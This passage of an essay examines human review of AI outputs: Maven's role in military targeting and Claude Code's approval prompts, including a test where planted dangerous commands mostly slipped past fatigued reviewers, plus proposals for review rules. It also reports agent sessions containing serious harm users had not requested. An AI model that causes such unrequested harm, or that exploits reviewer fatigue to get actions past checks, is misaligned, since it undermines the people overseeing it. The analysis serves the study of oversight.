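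The usual argument for speed is weak here because a building doesn't move. Suppose 1 percent of targets on a list are wrong, and reviewers with independent evidence would stop 60 percent of those and delay 5 percent of the correct ones by a day. By the formula above, the check is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 8 times as bad as a day's delay, and bombing a school is surely far worse than that. Surprise matters on the first day of a war, but Schiff's office says planners had weeks to prepare.

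Such a rule is harder to apply to moving targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor says that he and two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A commander who fears an ambush can't wait a day for outside evidence, so a rule that required it would sometimes get soldiers killed. For such cases, the military might do better to decide in advance what the software must show before anyone fires.

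Since Minab, the US military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts have more public information about civilian activity. The public information may well be the more useful change, since it can contradict the military's records. An AI check that read only the old database would have found nothing wrong at Minab. Maven still can't correct the main database.

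Outsiders can't tell whether commanders now check more carefully. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, a US Central Command official once said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of a particular set of strikes. But Shabibi reports that the number of strikes Maven assisted in its early years is classified. An auditor can use the log of police face searches to draw a sample, but would need a similar log of targets to do the same for strikes.

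### Approval prompts for AI agents

Much better figures exist for AI agents that write software. Anthropic's tool Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, so each command was only a proposal until a person agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users developed "approval fatigue", meaning they gradually paid less attention to what they were approving.

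Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To test how carefully people check, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped it. The share was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

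An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5 percent. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Adding the human review to the automated check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the tool and wants customers to leave agents running for longer, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so they had less to lose than programmers protecting their own files. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check blocked in the experiment, so readers cannot calculate the break-even point for either.

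Manual approval looks even worse because dangerous commands are rare. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and users stop 13.6 percent of those but also reject 3 percent of the harmless ones. For the approval prompts to do more good than harm, running a dangerous command would have to be about 2,200 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. Deleting a company's main database might be that bad, but few commands could do that much damage.

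Many users had already weakened the rule themselves. By mid-2026, 62 percent had at some point switched off the prompts, either entirely or for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its plans, and in October it announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

Results from real use also favor the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

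Users were far more willing to object to plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presented for a whole task. Some probably just wanted the work done differently, so this isn't a rate of errors caught, but it does show that they were reading the plans. Plans come up less often than commands, are easier to understand, and reach the user before the work starts, when changing course is easy.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one engineer who uses the automated check for all his own code but manually reviews work that affects other teams. That seems a sensible place to require human approval, since other people would have to live with the results.

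### What a workable rule would need

A rule for advanced AI should cover a short list of named actions, such as an arrest, a strike on a building or the deletion of records that have no backup. Reviewers who must approve everything soon stop reading, and experience with plans suggests they pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same reviewers fewer prompts and measuring whether they catch more of the dangerous ones.

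For each action on the list, the rule should also state what evidence the reviewer needs and require it to come from outside the system's report. A strike on a building might require a recent satellite image and a search of public records by someone who has not seen the recommendation. The rule should require the reviewer to look for evidence against the action too, because a capable system can always supply plenty of evidence for it. Genetic genealogy shows that investigators will wait for a decisive test if one exists, but there may be no such test for a recommendation about a merger or a prison sentence.

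The organisation then has to limit its actions to the number it has time to check. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each, at 30 minutes per case, can handle 320 cases a day. If the system produces 5,000 a day, the organisation has to hire more reviewers, shorten the list of actions that need review, or leave good recommendations unused. This limit is probably the hardest condition to keep, because a rival who skips the check can act faster. The reported decision to bypass warnings before the Iran strikes suggests that the limit might also be bypassed in an emergency.

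Someone must also measure whether the checks work. An organisation can plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands, to test whether reviewers catch them. It can also count how many sound recommendations reviewers block. It should log every action that began with an AI output so that auditors can sample them. Green would require such evidence before an agency adopts the system.

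Serious mistakes need to have consequences for the people who set the pace. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that when a strike gravely harms civilians, nothing requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and publicly account for what happened. An automatic pause would give commanders a reason to check before a strike, because they would lose the use of the system after a serious mistake. It could also tempt them to hide mistakes, so someone outside the chain of command would have to decide when the pause applies.

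The largest gap in the evidence concerns reviewers who are much less capable than the system. The experiments so far mostly use tasks that people can understand, such as comparing faces or reading a command. In the worked example, the reviewer with independent evidence stops 60 percent of the wrong recommendations, but nobody knows whether a person could do this when they can't understand the system's reasoning. It is also unclear how often AI checkers from different companies make the same mistakes.

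Researchers could start on the first question now by mixing 100 wrong recommendations from a strong system with several hundred sound ones. Half the reviewers would see only the system's summary, and the other half would also see the original records. If outside evidence helps as much as the example assumes, reviewers with the records would stop about 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, and those with only the summary would stop about 10. If the numbers were closer to 15 and 10, requiring independent evidence would add little protection for that kind of decision.
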